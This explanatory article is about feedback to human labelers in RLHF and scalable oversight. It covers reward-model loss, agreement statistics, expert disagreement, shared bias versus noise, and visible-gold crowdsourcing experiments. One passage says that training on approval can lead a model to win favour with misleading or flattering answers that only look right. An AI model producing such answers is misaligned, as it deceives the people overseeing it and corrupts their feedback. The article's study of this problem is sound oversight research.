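# Feedback to Human Labelers: Bringing Their Judgements Closer to Experts' in Scalable Oversight

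## What is feedback to labelers, and why is it needed?

Feedback to labelers is information about how their past labels compare with expert judgement, given so that their later labels come closer to it. A labeler (also called an annotator, rater or crowd worker) scores a language model's answers or picks the better of two. Companies and researchers use these labels to train and evaluate models, so a labeler's mistake can affect a model's behaviour, and the labeler may never learn of it.

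One such mistake is in a public set of preferences that the AI company Anthropic collected for training assistants. Someone had asked whom to call when locked out of a car. One answer recommended an app, Car2Go, as the fastest way to get a jump-start, and explained which button to press and which number to text. The other, much shorter, suggested the car manufacturer's emergency roadside assistance number, then needlessly asked whether the person was locked out. The labeler preferred the first answer, even though a jump-start is for a flat battery and doesn't unlock a car.

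*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents this pair, found among 100 labels that its method had flagged as suspect, as a case where the rejected answer was the sounder one. The reviewers were two of the paper's authors and two other people, none of them a specialist, so they can stand in for experts here only because the mistake is easy to see. The study had no step for telling the labeler about the mistake. The reviewers also checked 100 labels drawn at random from the same training data, where they disagreed with the original choice 13 times and called 18 pairs a tie.

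How confident an answer sounds can affect labelers' judgements. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had models write in an assertive or a cautious tone, asked crowd workers to mark the errors, and marked a subset themselves as an "expert" standard. The crowd workers missed more factual errors when the tone was assertive. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), an analysis of confident and hedging phrases in preference datasets, found that labelers marked down expressed uncertainty, but chose plain statements slightly more often than emphatic ones.

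### From a preference label to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such choices to train a language model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect human preferences and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that the reward model gives its answers high scores.

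The second step is where the labeler comes in. For one prompt $x$ the developers take two responses, and the labeler records which is better. That record is a preference label. The reward model, usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, gives each response a score $r$. Training then minimises a loss that rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

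$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The loss function subtracts the rejected response's score from the chosen one's and converts the difference into the probability that the chosen response wins. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. If the scores are equal, the probability is one half and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response leads by 2 points, the loss drops to 0.13. If it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes the two scores towards the labeler's order.

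The formula doesn't depend on whether the label was right. In the car example, training lowers the loss by raising the score of the useless advice above that of the roadside number. The size of the update is proportional to $1 - \sigma$ of the score difference, which is 0.88 when the chosen response trails by 2 points and 0.12 when it leads by 2. A wrong label therefore has the largest effect on a reward model that has already learned, from other labels, to rank the pair correctly.

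Scattered mistakes do limited harm. If many people judge the same pair and 87% of them pick the sound answer, the loss is lowest when the sound answer leads by about 1.9 points. That margin is smaller than perfect labelers would produce, but it is in the right direction. If 60% instead pick the wrong answer because it is longer, the best-fitting scores put the wrong answer ahead by 0.4, and collecting more labels from similar people only makes that estimate more precise. Feedback seems most worth trying for this kind of error, a systematic bias that many labelers share in the same direction.

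In the third step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score high. The labelers' habits can therefore affect answers that no labeler has read. *Relying on the Unreliable* suggests how this could happen with hedging. In it, a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. A language model trained on such scores could learn to drop its hedges, including ones it should keep.

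RLHF is no longer the only method used in this stage of training. Lambert describes it as one component alongside instruction tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits problems whose answers a program can check. Human preferences are still used for problems without such a check, where a labeler's mistakes are also harder to catch.

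### Feedback in the other direction

Feedback to a labeler is information, based on a project's expert standard, about labels that person has already given. Written instructions at the start of a job do not count, because they come before any labels. The "feedback" in RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) goes in the other direction, from the labeler to the model.

The simplest source of such feedback is a gold item, an item for which the project already has an expert label. The item is "visible" if the labeler sees that label after answering. Many quality checks use known answers but don't show them to labelers. For instance, Hosking and colleagues included responses that belonged to a different prompt, and labelers rated these below the other response in the pair over 97% of the time. Such a check can show researchers who is paying attention, but the labeler learns nothing from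 it unless somebody passes the result on.

"Expert judgement" is also a loose term for the verdict of whoever a project treats as its standard. Hosking and colleagues used the verdicts of the paper's three authors. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, took their "golden" labels from high-quality human raters. Closer agreement with a standard is an improvement only to the extent that the standard is right.

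### Scalable oversight and sandwiching

Scalable oversight is the effort to supervise AI systems on tasks that unaided people cannot judge reliably. Anyone can see that a jump-start will not unlock a car, but people are much worse at judging a summary of a long text because, as Min and colleagues point out, they cannot read the whole source to check it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions of scalable oversight. Amodei and colleagues (2016) used the term for the effective use of a limited amount of human oversight in training. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, use it for the supervision of systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

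Feedback to labelers fits the older definition well, since a few expert labels help more if they are also used to teach the people who produce the many other labels. It fits the newer definition less well, because although feedback can bring a labeler's judgements closer to the expert's, there may be no reliable reference to compare with once the model has surpassed the expert too. Most proposals in the field take other approaches. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes two prominent lines of work, adversarial protocols and the splitting of hard evaluations into simpler parts that people can supervise. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* finds no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such protocols in production.

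Sandwiching uses existing models to study the problem. Researchers pick a task that the model does better than the participants but worse than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model, and the experts then check how well the participants did. Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version with multiple-choice questions. People who could question a chatbot scored higher than the chatbot did alone and higher than they did unaided.

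In their full experiment, participants may not use any help from the experts, even material the experts wrote earlier, and the experts come in only at the end of each cycle. The rules are this strict because the participants stand in for humanity facing a model that nobody can check. Min and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson from sandwiching, that the person overseeing the model should have easy access to experts' knowledge. Under the strict rules, a labeler may not learn from expert labels on the task. Doing so may still improve the labeler's work, which is useful on tasks that still have experts, but the result would be poor evidence about a future without experts.

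### Other ways to deal with unreliable labels

When labels may be unreliable, a project has several options besides feedback. It can select its labelers, as Hosking and colleagues did when they admitted only native English speakers with a perfect approval record on Prolific, an online recruitment site. It can combine several people's labels for each item, which in Jain and colleagues' task raised accuracy from 75.1% for the average Prolific rater to 80.6% for the majority vote. It can model each labeler's reliability, which *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposes to do by adjusting the Bradley-Terry formula for how well a person's choices are likely to match their real preferences. It can give labelers AI assistance with the item they are labeling, such as a critique or search results. Or it can replace people with AI judges, perhaps working from written principles,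 which *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* describes as a partial substitute for continuous human judgement.

Selection, voting and reliability models do not change what labelers know. Voting also cannot remove a bias that most of the voters share. AI assistance may well improve a labeler's judgement of the current item, but that does not mean the labeler will judge the next item better without it.

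The strongest alternative to teaching human labelers is to use an AI rater. In Jain and colleagues' test of 1,918 sentences from a chatbot's answers, their AI rater was 87.7% accurate, well above the human majority vote. One reason to teach people anyway is that they did better on the 280 sentences where the AI rater's confidence was lowest, with 71.3% accuracy against its 60.5%. Giving people only those sentences raised the combined accuracy to 89.3%. Better labelers would improve this arrangement only modestly, since ten more points of human accuracy on those 280 sentences would add about one and a half points overall. Stronger AI raters may leave people with fewer and harder cases.

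### The basic cycle

Feedback to labelers, in its simplest form, goes through five steps:

1. The labeler judges a set of items without help.
2. The project compares these labels with an expert reference.
3. The project shows the labeler where the two differ.
4. The labeler judges new items, again without help.
5. The project measures how often the labeler agrees with experts on these unseen items.

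Step 3 involves the most design choices. The labeler in the car example might see only the word "incorrect", or the expert's choice, or the expert's choice with a reason (a jump-start does not open a door). The project might also wait until it has many labels and report a pattern, for example that the labeler tends to pick the longer response. If nobody has checked the labels individually, the project could use influence scores to choose which ones to discuss. These scores estimate how much each training label raises or lowers a reward model's loss on a chosen validation set.

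Projects can easily skip step 5 because correcting the old labels already helps. Min and colleagues planted length-biased errors in a training set, reversed the labels that their method ranked as most harmful, and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on examples where the concise response was better rose from about 50% to 64%. But correcting labels doesn't teach the labelers anything, so a labeler who made such mistakes would keep making them. In the same paper, Min and colleagues also simulated a labeler as a set of numerical weights and updated its priorities using expert labels. They measured its agreement with the simulated expert on the same pairs they had used for the update, so their result doesn't show how well it would agree on new pairs.

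People can also remember answers, so a labeler who sees the car question a second time can get it right from memory. A better test is a different question that again pairs a long, fluent but wrong response with a short, correct one.

Even a gain on unseen items may not come from the feedback. Jain and colleagues' raters improved with practice, so a before-and-after comparison would include gains from practice as well as from feedback. A second group that labels just as many items without feedback makes it possible to separate the two. Suppose agreement with experts rose from 70% to 78% with feedback and from 70% to 75% without it. Feedback would then account for three of the eight percentage points.

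## How far do labelers depart from experts, and when is a departure an error?

An agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often two people would agree by luck. On a choice between two responses where each side wins half the time, two people flipping coins agree on 50% of the pairs. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, subtracts this chance agreement from the observed agreement and divides the result by the largest gain over chance that anyone could make:

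$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the two people agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. When there are two labels and each person uses them equally often, 75% agreement gives a kappa of $(0.75 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.5$, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

Suppose instead that both people approve 90% of the answers they see. They would agree on 82% of them by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so 82% agreement gives a kappa of zero. Chance agreement had a milder effect in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), a study of how doctors grade AI answers. Three AI models sorted grading criteria into types and agreed 80% of the time, but chance would have produced 65%, so kappa was only 0.43.

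When nearly every item gets the same label, kappa depends on a handful of items. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators scored a language model's account of court judgments, mostly with top marks. Their scores were within a point of each other at least 89% of the time on every scale, and the paper warns that kappa is unstable and uninformative on its own for such data. Reporting plain agreement rates to labelers instead can hide their errors. If experts approve 90% of the gold items, a labeler who approves everything scores 90% despite missing every item the experts reject.

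### How closely experts agree with each other

In an early OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) hired labelers to choose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. The researchers served as the experts and labeled some of the pairs themselves. On one subset, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (standard error 2 points) and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (standard error 4 points), so the difference could easily be chance. These figures correspond to kappas of about 0.54 and 0.46 if each of the two options is chosen half the time. The researchers had trained and coached these labelers, so the result is weak evidence about crowd workers who start without preparation.

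Agreement also depended on the pair, ranging from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. The researchers' own agreement rates ranged from about 65% to 80%, and reached about 95% on pairs they had discussed with each other. The higher rate doesn't show whether discussion brought out details that one of them had missed or one simply deferred to the other.

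Disagreement among experts limits how closely any labeler can match them. Suppose each pair has a right answer, and two researchers each find it independently with probability $p$. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if they agree 73% of the time, $p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.73$ and $p$ is about 0.84. A labeler who was always right would then agree with a researcher only 84% of the time, and feedback based on the researcher's answers to the other 16% would make the labeler worse. A single expert's verdict is a poor basis for correcting a labeler on close pairs.

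More recent studies of medical and legal judgement also find that experts fall well short of full agreement. In HealthBench, a large test of AI models' medical answers, physicians mark whether an answer meets a given criterion. Two physicians did the same for a Japanese version, *JHealthBench-L* (2026). Three Swiss-trained lawyers scored a sample of 50 answers to law exam questions for *LEXam* (2025), and two licensed lawyers scored models' answers to Greek bar exam questions for *GreekBarBench* (2025). Six people with legal training reviewed technical documents for compliance with AI regulation in *AIReg-Bench* (2025). *What Users Cannot See* (2026) covers a less clear-cut subject, the quality of the emotional support that language models give.

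Some of these studies use weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses on a scale, or Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that can handle more than two raters. For both, 0 means agreement at the level expected by chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Task | Experts | Agreement among the experts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better summary | OpenAI researchers | 73% | Stiennon and colleagues |
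| Medical answers against criteria | 186 physicians | Unanimous on 77.5% of cases | Borgohain and Mariathas |
| Medical answers, Japanese version | 2 physicians | Kappa 0.51 | *JHealthBench-L* |
| Law exam answers | 3 lawyers | Weighted kappa 0.49 | *LEXam* |
| Greek bar exam answers | 2 lawyers | Alpha 0.74 | *GreekBarBench* |
| Compliance with AI regulation | 6 people with legal training | Alpha 0.65 | *AIReg-Bench* |
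| Emotional support | Expert annotators | Weighted kappa 0.40 to 0.80 | *What Users Cannot See* |

The tasks and measures differ too much to rank the fields using the table. For example, the physicians' 77.5% doesn't necessarily mean closer agreement than the researchers' 73%. The physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so chance alone would produce about 65% agreement, and their kappa is a little under 0.4.

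Experts in one field can also agree on one quality and differ on another. In the emotional-support study, the experts' weighted kappa was 0.80 for "soothe" and 0.40 for "endorse". The second estimate comes from only 60 responses and has a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64. A project could reasonably hold labelers to the experts' view of how soothing a reply is while having no firm standard for "endorse".

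Many projects merge several experts' verdicts into one reference, which changes what an agreement figure means. The two physicians in *JHealthBench-L* scored 0.756 against each other on balanced F1, a measure that gives "met" and "not met" equal weight. Against the reference that resolved their disagreements, they scored 0.858 and 0.898. Averaging also removes individual quirks, so, as *What Users Cannot See* points out, a rater may agree with the experts' average more closely than the experts agree with each other without being better than they are. To show that labelers have caught up with experts, a project has to compare both groups with the same reference, made without either group's votes.

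### Is the disagreement in the person or in the item?

Feedback to a labeler can help only if some of the disagreement comes from how that labeler judges. Borgohain and Mariathas tested this for physicians with 60,896 judgements of 29,511 cases, where a case is one answer paired with one criterion. Which physician gave the label accounted for 2.4% of the variation in labels, and the criterion accounted for 15.8%. Neither explained the remaining 81.8%. Seven physicians stood out as unusual graders, but leaving out their votes lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

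Telling these physicians that they are too strict or too lenient would therefore achieve very little. They may still have personal habits. A physician who is strict about emergency referrals and relaxed about tone would look average overall, and those habits would fall within the 81.8%, along with plain inconsistency. Feedback about particular kinds of case might still change those habits.

In *AIReg-Bench*, by contrast, two of the six legal reviewers leaned in opposite directions, and alpha rose from 0.65 to 0.79 when they were excluded. Simple feedback about leniency could have addressed those leanings. But dropping the most divergent raters usually raises agreement, so the increase doesn't prove that those two were wrong.

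Some disagreement comes from items that leave out information a grader needs. Among the HealthBench cases, missing context or ambiguous phrasing raised the odds of disagreement by a factor of 2.55, while genuine medical ambiguity had no measurable effect. Writing the cases better would reduce this kind of disagreement, but training the graders would not. Missing information explained only about 3% of the variation, though, and most of the physicians' disagreement remains unexplained. The physicians disagreed most on borderline answers, but this finding is partly circular because the study used the same votes to measure an answer's quality.

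People can also see the same flaw and label it differently. Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*, asked five crowd workers to judge whether each model answer contained all the relevant information from an article. The workers' multi-rater kappa for complete versus incomplete answers was 0.33. In one case, some workers noticed the same omission, sentences about sherpas who might not go back, but disagreed about whether it was major or minor. These workers needed a shared idea of what counts as major more than help reading the article.

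Asking labelers to judge smaller units can have a similar effect. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025), reviewers scored legal answers point by point instead of giving one mark on a five-point scale, and their agreement on correctness improved by 11%. A project with low agreement should probably try clearer scales and smaller questions before concluding that its labelers need correcting.

### Why shared errors survive voting

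The obvious remedy for individual mistakes is to ask several people. Suppose five labelers judge each item, each is right 75% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when at least three of them are:

$$\binom{5}{3}0.75^3\,0.25^2 + \binom{5}{4}0.75^4\,0.25 + 0.75^5 \approx 0.264 + 0.396 + 0.237 = 0.897$$

Together, five mediocre labelers would thus be as accurate as one good labeler, giving the right answer about 90% of the time. With more labelers, their combined accuracy would approach 100%, a result known as Condorcet's jury theorem.

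Voting improves accuracy less in practice. Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers started from almost the same accuracy, but combining about 5.5 ratings per sentence by vote raised it only from 75.1% to 80.6%, roughly nine points below what we would expect if their errors were independent. Either of two likely explanations could account for the whole gap.

Majority voting helps less when items differ in difficulty. Suppose each rater is right 95% of the time on the easy half of the sentences and 55% of the time on the hard half, for an average of 75%. Voting adds little on the easy half, where five raters are nearly always right, and raises accuracy on the hard half only from 55% to 59%. Overall, the majority is right about 80% of the time, even though raters make their mistakes on any given sentence independently.

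The other possibility is that raters share a mistake. Suppose a popular but wrong web page misleads four out of five raters on a fifth of the sentences, and raters are right 89% of the time on the rest. Average accuracy is again about 75%, and the majority of five is right about 80% of the time. On the misleading sentences, voting lowers accuracy from 20% to 6%, because most raters believed the page.

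A majority score of 80% is therefore consistent with either explanation, but adding voters would distinguish them. With 101 raters per sentence, majority accuracy in the first example would rise to about 92%, because a slight tendency towards the right answer adds up over many votes. In the second, it would stay at 80% however many people voted. Feedback can help most in the second case, because somebody can tell the raters that the page is wrong. In the first, raters are close to guessing, and learning the answer to one hard sentence may not help them with the next.

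The fact-checking data give some support to unequal difficulty as an explanation. The human majority scored 71.3% on the sentences where the AI rater was least confident, which implies about 82% on the others. This difference is too small to explain the gap alone, but an AI model's confidence is only a rough guide to what people find hard. The study also counted tied votes as "inaccurate", which may have lowered the majority's score slightly.

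In the summary comparisons, the experts' own errors offer a third explanation. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority vote of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. If the researchers were always right, three independent labelers should have reached 81%. But if each researcher is right 84% of the time, as estimated above, then a labeler who agrees with researchers 72% of the time is right about 82% of the time. The majority vote of three such independent labelers would be right 92% of the time and would agree with a researcher 78% of the time, close to the observed 77%. This is only a rough check because it combines figures from different subsets of the data, but it shows that voting can raise agreement less than expected because the reference is unreliable, as well as because labelers share a bias.

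### Random noise and systematic bias in a reward model

A reward model faces the same distinction, because it combines the labels of many people across many items. Suppose labelers recognise the better response but record the wrong side with probability $\varepsilon$, whichever side is better. If the better response would have won with probability $P$, it now wins with probability

$$\varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)P$$

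If $\varepsilon$ is below one half, this probability is above one half whenever $P$ is, so the reward model still learns the right order. The errors mainly increase the number of labels needed. At an error rate of 25%, a closely matched pair needs about four times as many for the same precision.

Now suppose that labelers make no slips but give a response a bonus $b$ for every extra hundred words. If $q$ is a response's true quality and $\ell$ its length in hundreds of words, they choose response 1 over response 0 with probability

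$$\sigma\big((q_1 - q_0) + b(\ell_1 - \ell_0)\big)$$

The scores that fit these labels best are $q + b\ell$, so the reward includes the length bonus. With $b = 0.5$, a response that is one point better but 300 words shorter scores half a point lower, and labelers choose the longer one 62% of the time. Reinforcement learning then makes the problem worse, since it may be easier for a language model to write longer answers than better ones.

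Stiennon and colleagues report evidence that fits both halves of this account. Leaving out the workers who agreed least with the researchers did not improve the reward model, and including low-confidence labels was better than dropping them, as we would expect if most of the remaining errors were random. In an earlier OpenAI project, by contrast, labelers preferred summaries that copied from the source text, and training on their choices produced summaries that they rated highly but the researchers thought fairly poor. These results are from 2020 or before, with small models and simple texts, but the reason for the difference does not depend on model size.

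Reward models can also learn subtler habits than a preference for copying. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) measured how labelers in two safety datasets ranked competing principles when no response could satisfy them all. Reward models trained on human preferences ranked the principles in much the same way. Language models trained with reinforcement learning matched the labelers' rankings less reliably, so labelers' priorities do not always carry over to the final model.

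Training a language model on labelers' approval can make their errors systematic, even if they weren't at first. The model can get approval for any answer that seems right, whether or not it is. Jain and colleagues warn that once people can no longer check a model's answers reliably, their feedback may reward misleading or flattering answers that are only superficially good. Labelers may rarely approve such answers at first, but each round of training favours the wrong answers they fail to catch, so their remaining errors become less and less random.

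Even simple inconsistency may skew ratings in one direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, studied repeated and near-identical items in two public datasets. One person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a routine greeting from the model, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another rated the harm of two requests for help sabotaging a reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0, although the requests differed only in wording. In one of the datasets, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, and the same person's ratings of equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

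The paper then scored each person's inconsistency in that dataset by comparing how much their ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, and across randomly chosen prompts. The more consistent half gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. Removing the highly inconsistent people changed whether the majority judged a prompt harmful for 18.6% of prompts. An appendix reports changes for 17 prompts when only the consistent half votes and 11 when only the inconsistent half does, but does not explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%.

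There was no expert label to show which verdict was right, so we can't say that 18.6% of verdicts were corrected. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. Their measure may count a careful person as inconsistent, because someone who separates mild prompts from severe ones within a theme will show more variation than someone who rates the whole theme as dangerous. The direct repetitions are stronger evidence, because no theory of harm can justify rating the same request both 100 and 0. A project could also give feedback without an expert by showing people their own conflicting ratings and asking which one they meant.

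### When is the expert the right standard?

Some departures from an expert's judgement are not mistakes. Stiennon and colleagues give an example in which seven labelers split four to three between two summaries. The original text was about a woman who was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law and was also having trouble with her bridal party. One summary mentioned both problems but wrongly claimed that she had doubts about trying on dresses. The other accurately reported her fear of crying and offending her mother-in-law but left out the rest. A labeler can notice all of this and still choose either summary, depending on whether they value accuracy or coverage more.

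Whether to correct that labeler depends on what the label is for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that labelers can have: extension, evidence and authority.

Under extension, labelers stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every case themselves. A label is wrong if the designers would have chosen differently, and the designers may overrule it without further argument. Correcting labelers and testing them on gold items both make obvious sense here. Coyne places the summary project in this group because its stated goal was to produce summaries that the researchers themselves judged good. The project's instructions generally ranked capturing the essence of a post above accuracy, so a researcher could cite that ranking when discussing the wedding pair. The same choice might be an error in a project for summarising medical records.

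When labels serve as evidence, labelers help establish something the designers don't already know. This may be a fact, for example whether a model gave the right dose of a drug. Coyne argues that designers have no special insight into such questions, so corrections should come from someone who does, such as a pharmacist. A labeler who confuses two units should certainly be told of the mistake.

Teaching in this case makes labelers less independent. Five people who have all learned the same rule from one pharmacist provide much less evidence than five who reached their answers separately. If the rule is wrong, all five will make the same mistake, and feedback will have turned scattered errors into a systematic bias. A project can limit the risk by drawing corrections from several experts and by keeping some labelers outside the feedback scheme as a check.

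A project may instead use labelers to learn what a community thinks, for example whether people find a popular song's lyrics offensive. It then needs a representative group and an honest record of the group's views. If an expert "corrects" the answers, the project loses the information it set out to collect. Coyne advises against both gold labels and agreement measures for this purpose, since low agreement may accurately reflect a divided public.

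When labelers act as an authority, they have a right to decide, much as jurors or elected representatives do. Coyne's example is whether a model should take a position on a politically contested question or refuse to answer. The group's right to decide comes from how the designers chose its members, ideally at random from the population. The designers would undermine that right by selecting people who agree with them, calibrating labelers with worked examples or overruling labelers who deviate. Telling a labeler that they misread the question or pressed the wrong button still seems harmless, because it leaves the decision with the labeler.

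One preference label often mixes several of these roles. A labeler told to choose the more "helpful, truthful and harmless" response has to consider the designers' taste, a matter of fact and a community's standards all at once. Coyne suggests that such instructions may partly explain why labelers agree so little, and recommends collecting separate judgements for each quality. Separate judgements would also improve feedback, because a labeler could learn that a claim was false without also being told that preferring a warmer tone was a mistake. But they require more labels per response, and somebody still has to decide how much each quality counts.

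The case for preserving disagreement extends beyond contested political questions. Buyl and colleagues imagine a user who tells a chatbot about tiredness and trouble concentrating. One labeler puts accuracy first, another wants the user to see a doctor, and a third wants to avoid frightening the user, so each prefers a different reply. All three aims are reasonable, and a single "correct" label hides the choice between them. It may also impose the majority's priorities on everyone else. If feedback teaches the minority to answer as the majority does, the dataset will no longer show that anyone disagreed.

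Some labelling tasks do have correct answers, however, and respect for different values doesn't justify keeping a wrong dose or an invented court case in the training data. Preserving every view is also difficult because, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, some responses may not express a view at all. For example, the person who rated one greeting at 10, 50 and 100 was not expressing a consistent minority view.

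Facts can still be hard to establish. In Jain and colleagues' study, the reference label for each sentence was a majority vote among three raters trained in fact-checking. The researchers discarded any sentence that one of the three thought needed no checking, and found the labels very accurate when they reviewed some by hand. A stricter project could give feedback only on items where several experts independently agree. Its corrections would rarely be wrong, but labelers would get no feedback on the hardest items, where they probably make most of their mistakes.

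## Do labelers become more accurate when shown the right answers?

Labelers who are shown the right answers usually become a few percentage points more accurate, at least on simple tasks, but it is seldom clear how much of the gain comes from learning. Most of the evidence comes from crowdsourcing, in which people do small paid jobs online. These workers drew boxes on photographs, sorted search results or looked up facts. None of them compared language models' responses, so the results are only indirect evidence about preference labels.

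A project can show labelers the right answers before the paid work starts or during it. Before the work, labelers practise on gold items, which are items with known right answers, and may have to pass a test to continue. During the work, the project mixes gold items in with the ordinary ones, and labelers learn that an item was gold only after answering it, when they are shown the right answer.

How much labelers learn from being told only that their answer is incorrect depends on the task. If they were choosing between two responses, they know which one the expert chose but not why. If they were choosing among four categories, three answers are still possible. If they had to find ten faces in a photograph, they have almost no idea what they got wrong.

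### Learning, effort and departures

Labels may improve after a project introduces visible gold because labelers learn from it, because they try harder once they know somebody is checking, or because the weakest labelers leave or the project blocks them. Suppose 80 labelers are right 80% of the time and another 20 are right half the time, for an average of 74%. If the 20 leave, average accuracy rises to 80% even though nobody has learned anything.

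The reason for the improvement may not matter much for a single dataset, but it matters to a project that wants to rely on the same people later, since extra effort may fade once the checks stop. When labelers leave, that can also change whose views the dataset contains. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) notes that spammers are hard to distinguish clearly from other annotators, and argues that filtering out spam distorts the distribution of labels.

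Improvement that comes from help with the current item can also be mistaken for learning. In *Working in Pairs* (2018), crowd workers who could talk to a peer did significantly better work on the shared tasks, but the conversations had only a limited effect on how well they later did alone on tasks of the same type.

### Drawing boxes around faces

*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) compared visible gold with several other ways of improving crowd work. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, drew a box around every face in a photograph. The set had 140 photographs, ten for each number of faces from 1 to 14. The workers were not beginners, since all of them had already qualified for box-drawing jobs and had instructions that included three correctly labeled examples.

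The researchers scored each face by dividing the area that the worker's box shared with the reference box by the total area the two boxes covered. A missed face scored zero. On a scale of 0 to 100, a box of the right size but shifted sideways by a tenth of its width scores 82. A worker who drew nine such boxes in a photograph of ten faces and missed the tenth would average 74, about what workers scored without any intervention.

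After submitting their boxes on a visible gold item, workers immediately saw the reference boxes alongside their own. They also saw a score for each box, how many faces they had missed, and how many of their boxes matched no face. In the regular version, workers got one gold item for every four ordinary ones.

| Condition | Mean overlap with the reference |
|---|---|
| Baseline: one rate for 1–7 faces, another for 8–14 | 73.7 |
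| Pay in proportion to the number of faces | 69.1 |
| Low fixed pay, with a bonus for each correct box | 59.5 |
| Image split into smaller jobs, faces marked by other workers | 71.7 |
| Image split into smaller jobs, faces marked from the reference | 67.5 |
| Several workers adding to the same image in turn | 55.6 |
| Visible gold at regular intervals, with a warning | 75.5 |
| Visible gold at regular intervals, with a bonus | 74.7 |
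| Visible gold at the start only, with a warning | 75.5 |
| Visible gold often at first, then less often, with a warning | 75.7 |
| Final design: adaptive visible gold with consequences | 79.3 |

Regular visible gold beat the baseline by 1.8 points. Changing the pay, splitting the images and having workers build on each other's boxes each failed to beat it. The pay result is not strong evidence against bonuses in general, because the workers in that condition had little guaranteed pay, and Hettiachchi and colleagues suspect that they were unwilling to do extra work for a promised bonus.

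The 1.8 points may also partly reflect something other than learning, because the workers who saw gold items were warned that poor results could bar them from future tasks. Replacing the warning with a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference, but every group that saw the reference boxes had either a warning or a bonus.

The gain is also less certain than its reported significance ($p < 0.01$) suggests. Each condition used a separate pool of workers, and only 24 people produced the baseline labels. The significance tests counted annotations rather than workers, even though one person's annotations tend to be similar in quality. A few unusually careful people in one pool could produce a difference of this size.

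### Before the work or during it

Showing workers gold items only at the start produced the same average quality as showing them at regular intervals. But in the start-only group, as in the baseline, quality fell as workers completed more images, while it held steady in the groups that kept seeing gold items. Workers are unlikely to have forgotten how to draw a box within one job, so the later gold items probably worked mainly by keeping them careful.

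Many workers in the visible gold conditions also left after a few images. Hettiachchi and colleagues welcome this as a sign that the quality checks deterred some people. If the workers who left were less careful, their departure would also have raised average accuracy.

Gold items in the middle of the work cost money, because the project pays for answers it already has. When shown at regular intervals, they made up 20 of every 100 items. The version that showed them often at first and then less often maintained quality just as well with only about 11 in 100. It placed them using the Fibonacci sequence (items 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on), then switched to one gold item per 19 ordinary ones after the fiftieth item. Workers can also recognise gold items once they have seen the answers, and may use browser plugins to warn each other about them, so a project has to keep replacing the gold items.

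In *Training Workers for Improving Performance in Crowdsourcing Microtasks*, Gadiraju, Fetahu and Kawase (2015) tested training with 1,200 workers on four types of small task. One group trained before starting, and another received training during the work whenever they got a question with a known answer wrong. Compared with no training, training improved performance by up to 5% and reduced the time per task by up to 41%. It also eliminated malicious workers, whose departure may account for some of the improvement. According to Hettiachchi and colleagues, every question in the group that trained during the work had a known answer. A real project couldn't do this, because it needs labels for questions whose answers aren't yet known.

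### How much of the largest gain is learning?

The final face-labelling design scored 79.3, 5.6 points (7.5%) above the baseline. It built on the version that showed gold items frequently at first, and added several features at once. A banner showed workers their running accuracy and quality tier, and higher tiers earned bonuses. Workers who failed a gold item immediately got another, and the system blocked anyone who failed three in a row and whose average was below the minimum.

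The version it was based on had already gained 2.0 points over the baseline. The other 3.6 points came with the bonuses, the blocking, the banner and the extra gold items. The blocking removed weak workers by design, and the bonuses and the banner gave the rest a reason to take more care. Only the extra gold items gave workers more to learn from, and the experiment did not test them separately.

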